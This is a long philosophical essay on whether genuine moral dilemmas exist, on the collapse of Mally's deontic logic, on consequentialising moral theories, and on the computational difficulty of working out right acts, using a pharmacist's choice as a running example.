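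A believer in dilemmas can reply that the student doesn't know whether his dilemma is genuine, so he has good reason to ask. McConnell answers that if we always have to behave as if there were a right answer, we have no grounds for thinking there ever isn't one. That doesn't seem to follow, since a teacher may have good evidence that some pupils cheated in an exam without being able to say which ones. More importantly, believers in dilemmas rely most heavily on cases in which advice about what to do would be no use.

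### Sophie's Choice

A fixed ranking of moral rules could resolve conflicts between different rules, but such a ranking isn't very plausible, since a serious promise can outweigh a slight harm while a serious harm outweighs a slight promise. Ranking also can't resolve a conflict in which a single rule produces both sides.

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, the guards will kill both. Her reason to save each child comes from the same rule, and it makes no sense to say that a rule overrides itself. No friend could help her by pointing out a consideration she had missed.

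Opponents of dilemmas reply that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, but that neither child is the one she ought to save. If A is saving the first child and B is saving the second, O(A or B) is true while OA and OB are both false. She can then do what is required of her, and both derivations fail because their first two lines are false. We already reason this way in easier cases. If someone can afford to support only one of several good charities, few people would say that he does wrong whichever he chooses.

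Giving to any of the charities is good, whereas each of Sophie's options involves sending a child to her death or letting both die. Some philosophers therefore say that she is in a *prohibition dilemma*, in which every available act is forbidden, rather than an *obligation dilemma*, in which more than one is obligatory. "You must support one charity or another" sounds like ordinary moral advice, but "you must condemn one of your children or the other" does not. The difference may show only that Sophie's situation is appalling, since choosing is still the only way she can save anyone.

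Williams and Marcus argued that the guilt people feel after such choices is evidence of genuine dilemmas. Whichever child Sophie saves, she will feel terrible guilt about the other, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. Guilt is appropriate only if one has done wrong, and hers would be appropriate whichever child she saved, so she does wrong either way.

McConnell objects that this assumes the conclusion. Everyone agrees that Sophie should feel dreadful, but that feeling might be regret, which doesn't require a belief that one has done wrong. In Edmund Santurri's example, an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain she causes but can still be sure she was right to operate. We can't tell from the strength of the feeling whether it is regret or remorse, because regret can be just as intense. One can insist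 that Sophie should feel guilt in particular only if one already believes that she did wrong.

Guilt might also be understandable in someone who has done nothing wrong. McConnell describes a case in which a seven-year-old boy sleds into a road and under a car, and dies at once. The driver, Bill, was obeying every rule and couldn't have seen the boy coming, but he feels guilty anyway. If he had said that the death was terrible but not his fault, and that he owed the parents no apology, he would have been correct, yet most of us would find it hard to imagine a person being so detached. So even if what Sophie feels is guilt, it doesn't follow that she did wrong.

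Similarly, if the pharmacist treats the five and then feels that he owes Ana's family an explanation, this doesn't show that he was obliged to treat her. W. D. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he let down.

### The hard case remains

Suppose the opponents persuade everyone to accept all four principles. Then OA and OB aren't both true, so Ana's case is not a genuine dilemma. But it may still be true that the pharmacist ought to treat Ana, that he ought to treat the five, or that he ought to treat one side or the other but may choose either. Each of these is consistent with all four principles, so he can't use the principles to decide between them.

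McConnell accepts this. Some critics had complained that denying dilemmas makes moral life too easy. He replied that it can still be very hard, because a person may have to act before knowing which of two claims takes precedence, and may never find out. Similarly, historians sometimes have evidence for each of two conflicting hypotheses and can't tell which is correct, but they don't conclude that neither is correct.

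A moral theory could also satisfy the principles without giving any guidance in Ana's case. According to the encyclopedia, a theory can fail to guide action by recommending incompatible acts or by recommending none. The philosopher Thomas Hill calls failures of the second kind "gaps". The four principles rule out incompatible recommendations but don't fill any gaps. A theory consisting only of the four principles would be consistent but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

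Logics that allow dilemmas don't help an agent choose either. In Greek legend, the goddess Artemis holds back Agamemnon's fleet until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia, so he can't both lead the expedition and spare her. In *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, Matchett (2011) replies to Beirlaen that even a fully worked-out version of his logic would not help Agamemnon choose. It could represent his two obligations without contradiction, but it could not explain why he acted on one rather than the other.

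The dispute still makes some difference to the pharmacist, although it doesn't settle whom he should treat. If he thinks he might be in a genuine dilemma, he may eventually decide that there is no right answer, and he may think he owes somebody an apology for a wrong as well as an explanation. If he is sure that there are no genuine dilemmas, he can hope to act without doing wrong.

### How the first deontic logic collapsed

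The choice of axioms can also go wrong in a way unrelated to dilemmas. In 1919, when everybody was talking about self-determination, Mally tried to clarify that word and decided that he first needed to understand "ought". He hoped that a set of axioms would provide the foundation for "an exact system of pure ethics".

His system of 1926 has five basic laws. He defined "A requires B" as "if A is the case, then B ought to be the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the laws roughly as follows:

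1. If A requires B, and if B then C, then A requires C.
2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires both B and C.
3. A requires B if and only if it ought to be the case that if A then B.
4. The unconditionally obligatory ought to be the case.
5. The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation.

Law 2 is a conditional form of agglomeration. Mally thought it held for willing but not for wishing, since a person may wish for each of two things without wishing for them together. When the person goes from wishing to willing, they have to sacrifice one of the two. On Williams's view, obligation is more like wishing as Mally understood it.

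These laws imply Menger's 1939 result, A ↔ !A, where !A again means "A ought to be the case". The encyclopedia gives a short proof that differs slightly from his. In it, U stands for the unconditionally obligatory. The first half of the proof shows that whatever is the case ought to be the case.

1. Suppose that A is true.
2. Then "if U then A" is true, because Mally counted any "if" statement with a true second part as true.
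3. !U requires U. By Mally's definition, this only means "if !U then !U".
4. So !U requires A (from 2 and 3, by law 1). That is, if !U then !A.
5. !U (law 4).
6. So !A (from 4 and 5).

The second half shows that whatever ought to be the case is the case. If !A were true and A false, U would require A, and "if A then not U" would also be true. By law 1, U would then require its own negation, which contradicts law 5.

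Mally's system rules out genuine dilemmas, but only because it rules out every unfulfilled obligation. The pharmacist can't treat all six patients, so it can't be true that he ought to. He also can't know which side he ought to treat until he has treated one side.

The opponents' reply about Sophie also cannot be made in Mally's system, because it depends on the difference between "she ought to save one child or the other" and "either she ought to save the first or she ought to save the second". Mally had remarked that statements of these two forms are not equivalent, but Menger pointed out that they are equivalent in Mally's system, which lets one cancel the "ought" from both.

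### Which laws are to blame?

Taken by themselves, laws 4 and 5 seem harmless, and the proof doesn't use law 2. The encyclopedia mainly blames laws 1 and 3.

Law 1 has counterexamples in ordinary life. Suppose that if John has stolen something, he ought to go to jail. John is ill, and as things stand he will die if he goes to jail. By law 1, if John has stolen something, he ought to die. The problem is that law 1 extends the obligation from going to jail to dying whenever "if he goes to jail, he will die" is true, for whatever reason.

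Law 3 is wrong for a similar reason. Suppose that it isn't raining. Then "if it is raining, the pharmacist ought to burn down his shop" counts as true, because its first part is false. Law 3 then implies that it ought to be the case that, if it is raining, he burns down his shop. Removing law 4 alone wouldn't prevent the collapse, because the first half of the proof requires only that something ought to be the case, which law 3 also guarantees.

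One way to repair the system is to keep the laws and change the logic underneath them. In *relevance logic*, an "if" statement needs a connection between its two parts, so "if U then A" no longer follows merely from the truth of A. Neither half of the collapse is then provable, and many of the theorems that Mally found plausible survive. Another proposal is to use intuitionistic logic, which does without the principle that every statement is either true or false. This works less well. It blocks the proof that whatever ought to be the case is the case, but every fact still ought to be the case. It also makes "permitted", on the usual definition, equivalent to "obligatory". (The resulting system turned out to be almost identical to a logic that computer scientists use to verify circuits.)

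The other approach keeps Mally's logic and changes the laws. In one version, "requires" is an undefined term, and "A ought to be the case" means that a logical truth requires A. Law 1 becomes a rule that applies only when "if B then C" is provable. Nobody can prove by logic alone that John will die if he goes to jail, so the rule doesn't imply that he ought to die. With these changes, law 3 is harmless and can stay. The result is essentially standard deontic logic, which still has some odd theorems, such as that every provable statement ought to be the case.

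John's case also bears on the first argument against dilemmas. Inheritance is narrower than law 1 because it applies only to what an act unavoidably brings about. But if John's illness makes it physically certain that he would die in jail, inheritance still implies that if he ought to go to jail, he ought to die. An opponent of dilemmas can reply that if jail would certainly kill him, he ought not to go there.

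That reply is less convincing in the pharmacy case. If the pharmacist ought to treat the five, inheritance implies that he ought to leave Ana to die, because treating them makes her death unavoidable. Many people who favour the five would rather say that he ought to treat them *although* Ana will die, though someone might accept the implication as a harsh way of stating the truth. If those who reject it are right, inheritance is false and the first argument fails, for a reason that doesn't assume that dilemmas exist. The second argument is unaffected, because it doesn't use inheritance.

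## Can every moral theory be redescribed as consequentialist?

Consequentialism tells people to do whatever has the best outcome. A consequentialist can say that a pharmacist who keeps his promise to Ana whatever happens is rejecting only one account of which outcomes are better, even though he seems to be rejecting consequentialism itself. If he cares so much about promises, he can count a broken promise as a bad feature of an outcome, and then keeping his promise is doing what is best.

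Philosophers call this move *consequentialising*. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes a method that James Dreier published in 1993, which is to build whatever features of an act count as relevant in a theory into the act's consequences. This requires defining an outcome broadly, as everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself. The outcome of treating the five then includes a broken promise as well as the years they gain.

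### The recipe applied to Ana

One of the three definitions the pharmacist considered earlier was that an act is right if and only if it breaks none of the agent's promises. To consequentialise this definition, or restate it as a rule to do what is best, we rank every outcome with a broken promise below every outcome without one, and treat all outcomes within each group as equally good. Treating Ana then has the better outcome, even if the five would gain 60 years each. If she releases the pharmacist from his promise, neither outcome includes a broken promise, so they are equally good and he may do either, just as the original definition implied.

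The recipe also works for people who think promises matter but can be outweighed. Suppose a broken promise counts as much as the loss of 10 years of life. If the five would gain 9 years each, treating them is worth 45 − 10 = 35, less than Ana's 40. If they would gain 11 years each, it is worth 55 − 10 = 45, and the pharmacist should break his promise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a procedure that doesn't even require identifying the relevant features. It ranks the outcome of every act a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative the theory forbids. If this always works, people with opposite views about Ana can all claim to maximise the good, and "maximise the good" means no more than "do what is right".

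We can also restate consequentialist theories in non-consequentialist terms. Suppose a Kantian holds that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure, we get a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as classical utilitarianism. So being able to restate a theory in consequentialist terms is no evidence that consequentialism is correct.

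### Brown's definition

Brown doubts that "consequentialism" has one correct definition. He therefore chooses a definition that makes it as easy as possible to redescribe theories as consequentialist without letting the word mean just anything, and argues that some theories still cannot be redescribed this way.

He starts with a theory's *deontic output*, everything it implies about which acts are right and wrong. Two theories are *deontically equivalent* if they have the same output. Consequentialism, C, doesn't determine which acts are right or wrong until we add a theory of the good, G, which ranks outcomes. To consequentialise a moral theory M, we look for a G such that C and G together are deontically equivalent to M.

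This doesn't yet show that M itself is consequentialist. In Brown's comparison, someone hires a painter to turn a red house blue, but the painter builds a blue copy and leaves the original red. Similarly, C and G together may match M's verdict on every act, but M may imply nothing about which outcomes are good.

Brown closes the gap by letting the consequentialist stipulate that "the good" means whatever ought to be maximised, in the sense that maximising it is both necessary and sufficient for acting rightly. Necessity alone would be too weak a condition, since every right act maximises the number of integers, which no act can change. If the right acts according to M are exactly those that maximise G's ranking, then M implies that we ought to maximise this ranking, so the ranking is the good by stipulation.

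Consequentialism, as Brown defines it, is not a tautology, because it implies that exactly one thing ought to be maximised, and a moral theory can deny that. It looks like a tautology because it says that the thing that ought to be maximised ought to be maximised. Brown's answer depends on the word "the", since "the F is F" is true only if exactly one thing is F. For example, eighteenth-century chemists introduced "phlogiston" as a name for the substance that burning things release. "The substance that burning things release is released by burning things" sounds true by definition, but it is false if there is no such substance. Consequentialism would be trivial if it said only that *anything* that ought to be maximised ought to be maximised.

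### Three conditions

Brown represents a moral theory as a rule that picks out the right options in every choice any agent might face, where each choice has finitely many options. He proves that a theory is consequentialist in his sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: if two agents had to choose from the same outcomes, the same ones would be right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every choice, at least one option is right.
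- *Dominance*: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second is wrong in every choice that includes the first.

Anyone who maximises a single ranking of outcomes meets all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown constructs a ranking from choices between two options. He counts A as at least as good as B if A is right when only A and B are available. Since there are no dilemmas, the ranking compares any two outcomes.

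The ranking also can't contain a cycle. Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, but C is better than A. When only A and C are available, C is right and A is wrong, so by dominance A is still wrong when all three are available. B can't be right, because A would then also be wrong in a choice between A and B alone, and it isn't. With B wrong, C can't be right either, because B would then also be wrong in a choice between B and C alone, and it isn't. So no option is right, which contradicts the second condition. Agent neutrality then makes the ranking the same for everybody.

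For each condition, Brown gives a kind of theory that violates it. Theories that treat rights as *side constraints* violate agent neutrality. On these theories, which Brown takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a person must not violate a right even to prevent other people from violating more. Promises can work the same way. Suppose the pharmacist could break his promise to Ana to stop two colleagues from breaking theirs. If his duty is to break none of *his* promises, he must keep his word to Ana. But the two-level ranking lets him do either, because both outcomes contain a broken promise and are therefore equally good. If we rank outcomes by the number of broken promises instead, he must break his promise to Ana.

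Absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition. Suppose the pharmacist has promised all five doses to Ben as well as to Ana. If an act is right only when it breaks none of his promises, everything he can do is wrong, but under the two-level ranking everything he can do is right, because all the outcomes are equally bad.

Dominance is less intuitive. Brown's main counterexample is a *satisficing* theory, on which an option is right if it is good enough, here meaning that its total welfare is at least 80 per cent of the total in every alternative. If the pharmacist measures welfare in years and the five would gain 7 years each, their total is 35. That is more than 80 per cent of Ana's 40, so he may treat either Ana or the five. If Cara also needs all five doses and would gain 45 years, the threshold rises to 36, so treating Ana is still right but treating the five is wrong. A single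 ranking can't account for both cases, because the two outcomes would have to be equally good in the first and Ana's would have to be better in the second.

A theory that refuses to compare one person's welfare with another's has the same problem. In Brown's version, an option is wrong only if some alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If the pharmacist can either treat the five or give Ana a weak preparation that adds 20 years to her life, both are right. If he can also give her the full 40 years, the weak preparation becomes wrong while treating the five remains right. (Brown's third example is a theory that allows people to give up their own welfare for a smaller benefit to others.)

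Brown thinks this is good news for consequentialists, since a view that has implications for whether dilemmas are possible isn't empty. It also lets their opponents say that there is no such thing as "the good", instead of saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. This denial sounds odd coming from a satisficer, who presumably thinks welfare is good, but it only means that there is no single thing we must always maximise.

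### Value relative to the agent

Dreier and the philosopher Douglas Portmore hold that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent. They deal with side constraints by letting the ranking of outcomes differ between agents. The pharmacist can then rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise and his two colleagues break theirs above the one in which he alone breaks his. A bystander would rank them in the opposite order.

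Portmore, in *Précis*, tries to give rankings like the pharmacist's an independent basis, so that they aren't merely invented to fit a verdict. He orders outcomes by how much reason the agent has to desire them. Suppose he can either save his own daughter or ensure that a stranger saves the stranger's daughter, who is slightly more gifted, and that the second outcome is slightly better impersonally. Portmore thinks he still has more reason to want the first, and that a parent who didn't would be open to moral criticism. Most people would probably agree, and they can do so before deciding whom he ought to save. The case of promises is less clear. Portmore's side can argue that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, but a pharmacist who hopes that two other patients will be let down so that his own record stays clean may seem rather self-absorbed.

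Brown replies that agent-relative value doesn't fit his definition, which requires exactly one ranking. He thinks it is natural to represent such value by ranking pairs of an outcome and a person. But how one outcome for the pharmacist compares with another for his colleague never affects what either should do. We can change such comparisons without changing what anyone should do, so a theory that maximises one ranking of pairs also maximises many others.

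I don't think this objection is very damaging. A defender of agent-relative value can leave out the comparisons between people and give each agent a separate ranking. Brown would say that we then each have our own thing to maximise and there is no single good, but this seems to be mostly a disagreement about what to call "the good". His proof uses agent neutrality only in the last step, to extend one agent's ranking to everyone. Without that step, it shows that separate rankings can match any theory that satisfies the other two conditions. So agent-relative consequentialism still excludes dilemmas and violations of dominance.

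One could go further and let an outcome's value depend on which other options are available. Treating the five could then be as good as treating Ana when Cara is absent, but worse when Cara is present. This avoids the dominance problem, but "maximise the good" then rules out very little.

### Making room for dilemmas

Dreier denies that theories containing dilemmas are plausible, so he doesn't need to match them. Others have tried to match them, including the philosopher Martin Peterson, who proposed circular rankings in which every option is worse than some other, so all are wrong. This has a strange result in the pharmacy, where the pharmacist can treat Ana, treat the five or treat nobody. If all three are wrong, and no two outcomes can each be better than the other, then letting all six die must be better than treating Ana or better than treating the five.

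Another proposal is that two outcomes can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then two incomparable options are both wrong. Brown objects that an option can be among the best without being at least as good as every other. Suppose he promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If the cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable in impressiveness, she has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, if nothing is better than treating Ana, a consequentialist should permit it.

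Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, raises a different problem. Suppose keeping promises and avoiding harm are incomparable values, and a demon threatens a friend with 20 years of excruciating pain if you meet her at a café as you promised. The proposal turns this into a dilemma, but even people who believe in dilemmas would say you should stay at home. One could stipulate that the values are incomparable only within a certain range, but the only apparent reason to choose one range over another is that it produces dilemmas where we expected them. Suikkanen examines five strategies and finds that each either puts dilemmas in the wrong places or relies on unsupported assumptions of this kind.

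Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that the other approaches are inadequate and that impossible acts should count as options. The pharmacist can't treat all six patients, but if "treat all six" is an option, it has a better outcome than anything he can do, so everything he can do is wrong. This handles his dilemma without any circles, but it would also turn every shortage into a dilemma unless we had a way to decide which impossible acts to include. Talbot also recommends looking beyond right and wrong to degrees of wrongness, and to what people ought to do given that they will do something wrong. That would help the pharmacist, who still has to choose even if all his options are wrong.

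### Equal verdicts and equal theories

Suppose someone does find a ranking that matches a theory's verdicts perfectly. Dreier claims that the original theory and its consequentialist counterpart are then the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He suspects that we have no concept of a good outcome that is independent of what we ought to choose.

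Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, objects that moral theories also explain *why* acts are right. A Kantian and a utilitarian might agree about every act, but the Kantian would appeal to respect for persons and the utilitarian to total welfare. He also thinks many opponents of consequentialism do have an independent idea of goodness. Nozick described a view on which we should maximise happiness but must never sacrifice one human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and we can trade one person's against another's, while the constraint divides acts into permitted and forbidden. It seems reasonable to call only happiness "goodness" here.

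Someone with this view can recognise that some acts are better but wrong. One of Schroeder's examples is a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. If the five would gain 9 years each, the pharmacist might likewise say that treating them would have the better outcome, but that he made Ana a promise. If we consequentialise his view, he has to say that treating the five would have the worse outcome. He makes the same decision, but he can no longer explain what he regrets about it in quite the same way.

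Schroeder also points out that two common arguments for consequentialising conflict. Portmore recommends it because he thinks consequentialism has a compelling feature that other theories lack. But if Dreier is right, those theories were already consequentialist and so can't have lacked it. And if "best" just means "most worthy of choice", the claim that we may always do what is best is unimpressive. Mark Schroeder, a different philosopher, doubts that "good relative to the pharmacist" has much to do with "good" in the ordinary sense. If he is right, a theory that maximises it may lack whatever made maximising the good attractive.

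Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, denies that a theory and its consequentialist redescription give the same verdicts. Suppose the pharmacist gives Ana the doses only because her family will pay him well. Kant would say that the pharmacist does what duty requires but doesn't act *from* duty, and Hurley regards this as a second verdict on the act itself. A ranking based only on whether he kept his promise leaves that verdict out. We could also rank outcomes by his reasons, but then the best outcome is just that he does the right thing for the right reasons, which Hurley thinks only restates Kant's theory. The first half of the argument depends on counting an assessment of motives as a verdict on the act, which many philosophers would dispute. The second half may prove too much, since a ranking based on broken promises also just restates the rule about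 promises.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, accepts for the sake of argument that consequentialism is compelling. He explains its appeal by saying that we think of acting as producing an outcome, so only a bad outcome could make an act wrong. In one hypothetical case, a villain who can make people vanish at will makes one person vanish to save five. In another, all six are about to vanish and he saves the five. Both cases end with five people alive and one gone, so if acting is only producing an outcome, the villain has done the same thing in both. Including the act in the outcome doesn't help, because the outcomes then differ only if the acts already do.

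The argument also applies to promises. Suppose two pharmacists each treat the five and let Ana die, but one had privately promised her the drug. The consequences may be the same in both cases, and the difference is the earlier promise. Muñoz calls the promise a *responsive* reason, one that comes from the agent's situation and not from what the act will bring about. Anyone who counts it as a reason accepts that more matters than what an act produces, and so loses the reason for thinking that bringing about the best outcome must always be permissible. This is a serious problem for Portmore, though he could look for another reason to be a consequentialist. It doesn't affect Dreier, who never claimed that consequentialism had a special appeal.

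### What a definition has to exclude

Killoren (2008), in *Consequentialism, Time, and Value*, points out that it is boring to ask whether consequentialism is compatible with common-sense morality if people may stipulate what "consequentialism" means, because they can easily choose a definition that guarantees either answer. He wants a definition that fits how philosophers use the word, and he defends one from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, on which an act's rightness depends only on its consequences, not on its circumstances, its intrinsic nature or anything that happened before it.

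The promise to Ana came before the act, so on this definition no theory that gives it weight in itself is consequentialist. Brown's definition includes a theory that ranks outcomes by the number of broken promises, whoever breaks them, but excludes satisficing utilitarianism. Killoren's does the reverse. Both definitions have content because each excludes theories that someone might seriously hold. A definition that allowed the ranking to vary with the agent and the options, and to contain cycles when necessary, would exclude hardly anything.

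But a definition can exclude many theories and still not help the pharmacist decide. Agent neutrality and dominance only restrict how the verdict on his choice fits with verdicts on other choices and for other people. In Ana's case alone, Brown's conditions rule out only the claim that everything he can do is wrong. They allow a ranking of outcomes that makes treating Ana best and another that makes treating the five best. To get an answer, he needs a theory of the good that excludes some of these rankings and that he can apply without already knowing which act is right. "A broken promise is as bad as the loss of 10 years of life" meets both requirements, whether or not it is true. "The best outcome is the one that contains the right act" is like Sidgwick's sham-axioms and meets neither requirement.

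## Once the terms are fixed, is the answer easy to work out?

Suppose the pharmacist defines an act as right if and only if no available act yields more years of life in total. Working out the answer in Ana's case then takes one multiplication and one comparison. But in other cases, the definition and the facts may determine which act is right even though nobody can find out which one it is.

### Facts that nobody has

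Sartre's student lacked the facts he needed to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Whatever he did for his mother was sure to help her, but if he left, he might spend the war in a Spanish camp, or filling in forms in an office in England or Algiers.

Suppose he uses an exact definition, on which an act is right if and only if no alternative has higher expected welfare. Suppose also that staying is certain to produce 10 units of welfare, and that joining produces 100 if he makes a difference to the war and none if he doesn't. If p is the probability that he makes a difference, joining has an expected value of 100p, so he ought to join if p is above 0.1 and stay if it is below. The answer now depends only on p, but he has no good way to estimate it. If he used 0.5 because he had no idea, he would conclude that he ought to join, but only because he had turned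 his ignorance into a number.

He can at least use the definition to work out what the missing fact is worth, though nobody knew it. If p is exactly 0.1, joining and staying both have an expected value of 10. If he knew in advance whether joining would make a difference, he would join only when it would, for an expected value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The information is therefore worth up to 9 units, nearly as much as staying with his mother.

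A definition based on actual outcomes is no easier to use. It implies that one choice was right, but he might learn which only after the war, if ever. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) lists related problems for anyone who judges acts by their outcomes, such as how far into the future to look and how little information is enough for a reasonable decision. A longer definition could include a time limit or a minimum standard of evidence, but it wouldn't supply the evidence.

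### The pharmacist's knapsack

The pharmacist does know the facts, but he still has to work out which patients to treat. Suppose that each patient needs a fixed number of doses, that a partial treatment does no good, and that he wants to get the most years of life from his stock. Mathematicians call this the *knapsack problem*, after a hiker choosing what to pack under a weight limit. Ana's case is a small instance. Six patients form 64 possible groups, counting the empty one, and he has enough doses for 33 of them: Ana alone, or any selection from the other five.

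With more patients, the pharmacist might want a shortcut. An obvious one is to treat people in order of years gained per dose, but this doesn't always save the most years. It works in Ana's case, since she gains 8 years per dose and the others gain 6. It fails if he has five doses and two patients, Dan and Eve. Dan needs one dose and would gain 12 years. Eve needs all five and would gain 50 years, or 10 per dose. Following the rule, the pharmacist treats Dan first and has too few doses left for Eve, so he saves 12 years when he could have saved 50.

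He can improve the rule by going down the list until he reaches a patient he doesn't have enough doses left for. He then compares the total years gained by everyone before that patient with the years that patient would gain alone, and chooses the option that gains more. This always yields at least half of the best possible total, provided that his stock could cover any one patient. Treating all of these patients together would use more doses than he has, all at the best rates on the list, so their combined total is at least as high as anything he could achieve. The larger of the two options must therefore be at least half of the best possible total.

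Achieving half of the possible years may not be good enough. If the right act is the one that yields the most years, an act that yields 60 per cent of them is wrong, however sensible the method that led to it. Stenseke concentrates on exact answers partly because anyone who accepts an approximate answer has to justify how close is close enough, which is a further moral question.

With only five doses, though, the pharmacist can use an exact method. For each number of doses from none to five, he writes down the best total he can get from the patients he has considered so far. For each new patient, he compares the best total without them to the total if he treats them, which is their years plus the best total for the doses left over. After Dan, the entries are 0, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12. Eve can change only the last one, which becomes the larger of 12 and 0 + 50. Sixty patients would require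 about 300 comparisons, whereas checking every possible group of those patients would take about 37 years at a billion groups a second.

The method becomes impractical when the quantities are large and measured in very small units. The table needs an entry for every possible amount, so each extra digit makes it ten times as long, and amounts of twenty digits would make it far too long to fill in. A town pharmacist will never face this, but a health service dividing a budget among thousands of programmes has the same kind of problem with much bigger numbers.

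### Which hardness claims survive?

The knapsack problem is *NP-hard*. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which we can quickly check a proposed solution. "Can he save at least 200 years with this stock?" belongs to NP, because anyone can add up the years and doses for a suggested group of patients. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every question in NP.

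The knapsack problem is NP-hard because *subset sum*, a problem known to be NP-hard, is a special case of it. Subset sum asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given target. If each patient gains one year for every dose they need, the pharmacist with 1,000 doses can save 1,000 years only if some of the patients' needs add up to exactly 1,000. A fast method for every knapsack problem would therefore solve every subset sum problem as well.

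This rules out a fast method only if P and NP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Stenseke states it as an assumption.

A stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof that the checker Lean verified, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). So a problem's being NP-hard does not show that it takes exponential time. Even if P and NP differ, the number of steps might grow like 2 to the power √n, which is slower than exponential but still eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. Going from 100 variables to 400 would then raise the number of steps from about a thousand to about a million, whereas 2ⁿ steps would be out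 of reach at either size.

Stenseke's own first results need no unproved assumption. He imagines an agent who can ask an oracle what any act or combination of acts would achieve. To find the best of n single acts, the agent asks n questions. To find the best combination of any size, she asks 2ⁿ − 1, and if the order of the acts matters, the number grows like n factorial. Four acts require 15 questions if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. She can't skip any, because if no rule connects the value of a combination to the values of its parts, the one she hasn't asked about might be the best. For example, Dan and Eve might share a house and reinfect each other unless both are treated. This particular difficulty doesn't arise in the knapsack problem, because the years add up.

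Real agents also have to predict outcomes without an oracle. Stenseke gives the example of a runaway trolley whose path depends on a network of yes-or-no facts, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining and whether the staff are stressed. Calculating probabilities in such networks, exactly or approximately, is NP-hard in general, although it is easy for a simple chain of causes. If P and NP differ, no fast method works for all networks. Planning is harder still when some facts stay hidden, as they did for Sartre's student. Over an unlimited future, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, even if P equals NP.

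Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is true if a perfect machine must solve every problem that anyone could pose. But these results are about the hardest cases, and they don't show how often such cases come up. They also count against utilitarianism only as a method for making decisions. As Stenseke points out, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered it as a standard of right action, and an act can meet a standard even if nobody could have calculated that it would.

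### Looking wider or looking further

An agent who can't calculate everything has to leave something out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, distinguish two ways of doing so. She can reduce *breadth*, the number of parties and links between them that she keeps track of, or *depth*, the number of steps into the future that she works through. In their model, breadth b and depth H cost

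αb + βbHᵖ

where α, β and p are constants. If all three are 1, the cost is b(1 + H). An agent with a budget of 60 can then follow 6 parties and links for nine steps, or 12 of them for four.

In one example, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation among five users of a platform: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. She can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Looking two steps ahead, she scores the wider sanction at −0.088 and the narrower at −0.297, so the wider one seems better. Looking ten steps ahead, she scores the wider sanction at −0.715 and the narrower at −0.581, so the narrower one seems better. Sanctioning the connector cuts the moderates off from the extremists at once, but it also causes resentment that slowly spreads through all the connector's links. Calculating much further ahead still favours the narrower sanction.

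Two moderators could therefore agree about what welfare is, how users affect one another and which sanctions are available, and still reach opposite verdicts because one stopped calculating sooner. Too little breadth can have the same effect. A moderator who puts the extremists and the connector in one category has to treat all three alike, and so never considers the better option.

None of this depends on whether P and NP differ, or on the refuted hypothesis. Part of it is counting, since tracking more parties for one more step takes more work. The exact formula is a choice, and it leaves out the work of searching through alternative plans, which Kanwal and colleagues say can grow exponentially in the worst case. The reversal also depends on the numbers they chose, such as resentment fading by 5 per cent per step. It proves that stopping early can change a verdict, but it doesn't show how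 often this happens.

### Moral theories written for a computer

Computers can also check moral arguments. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the premises and definitions by the stated rules. It can't confirm that the premises are true or that the definitions capture what anyone meant. People still have to judge that, and it helps to see where they did.

Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods, because she can't act without them. She must therefore claim a right to them, and since the same reasoning applies to everyone who acts, she must grant them the same right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) defined agents, purposes, goods and rights in a logic that can handle "ought", "necessarily" and "I", and derived Gewirth's principle by computer. They needed a premise leading from what an agent must regard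 as good to what ought to be the case. Critics of Gewirth have long attacked that step, because I may need freedom to act even if nobody has a duty to leave me free. The derivation doesn't answer these critics, since it assumes the premise they reject.

Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* uses one interpretation of Kant to conclude that jokes are permissible and lies are not. Kant's test is whether a person could act on a maxim, or principle of action, without contradiction in a world where everyone acted on it. Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction he meant. On one reading, the act would be inconceivable in that world. On another, it would conflict with the natural purposes of rational beings. Singh chose a third, practical reading, on which the act would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose.

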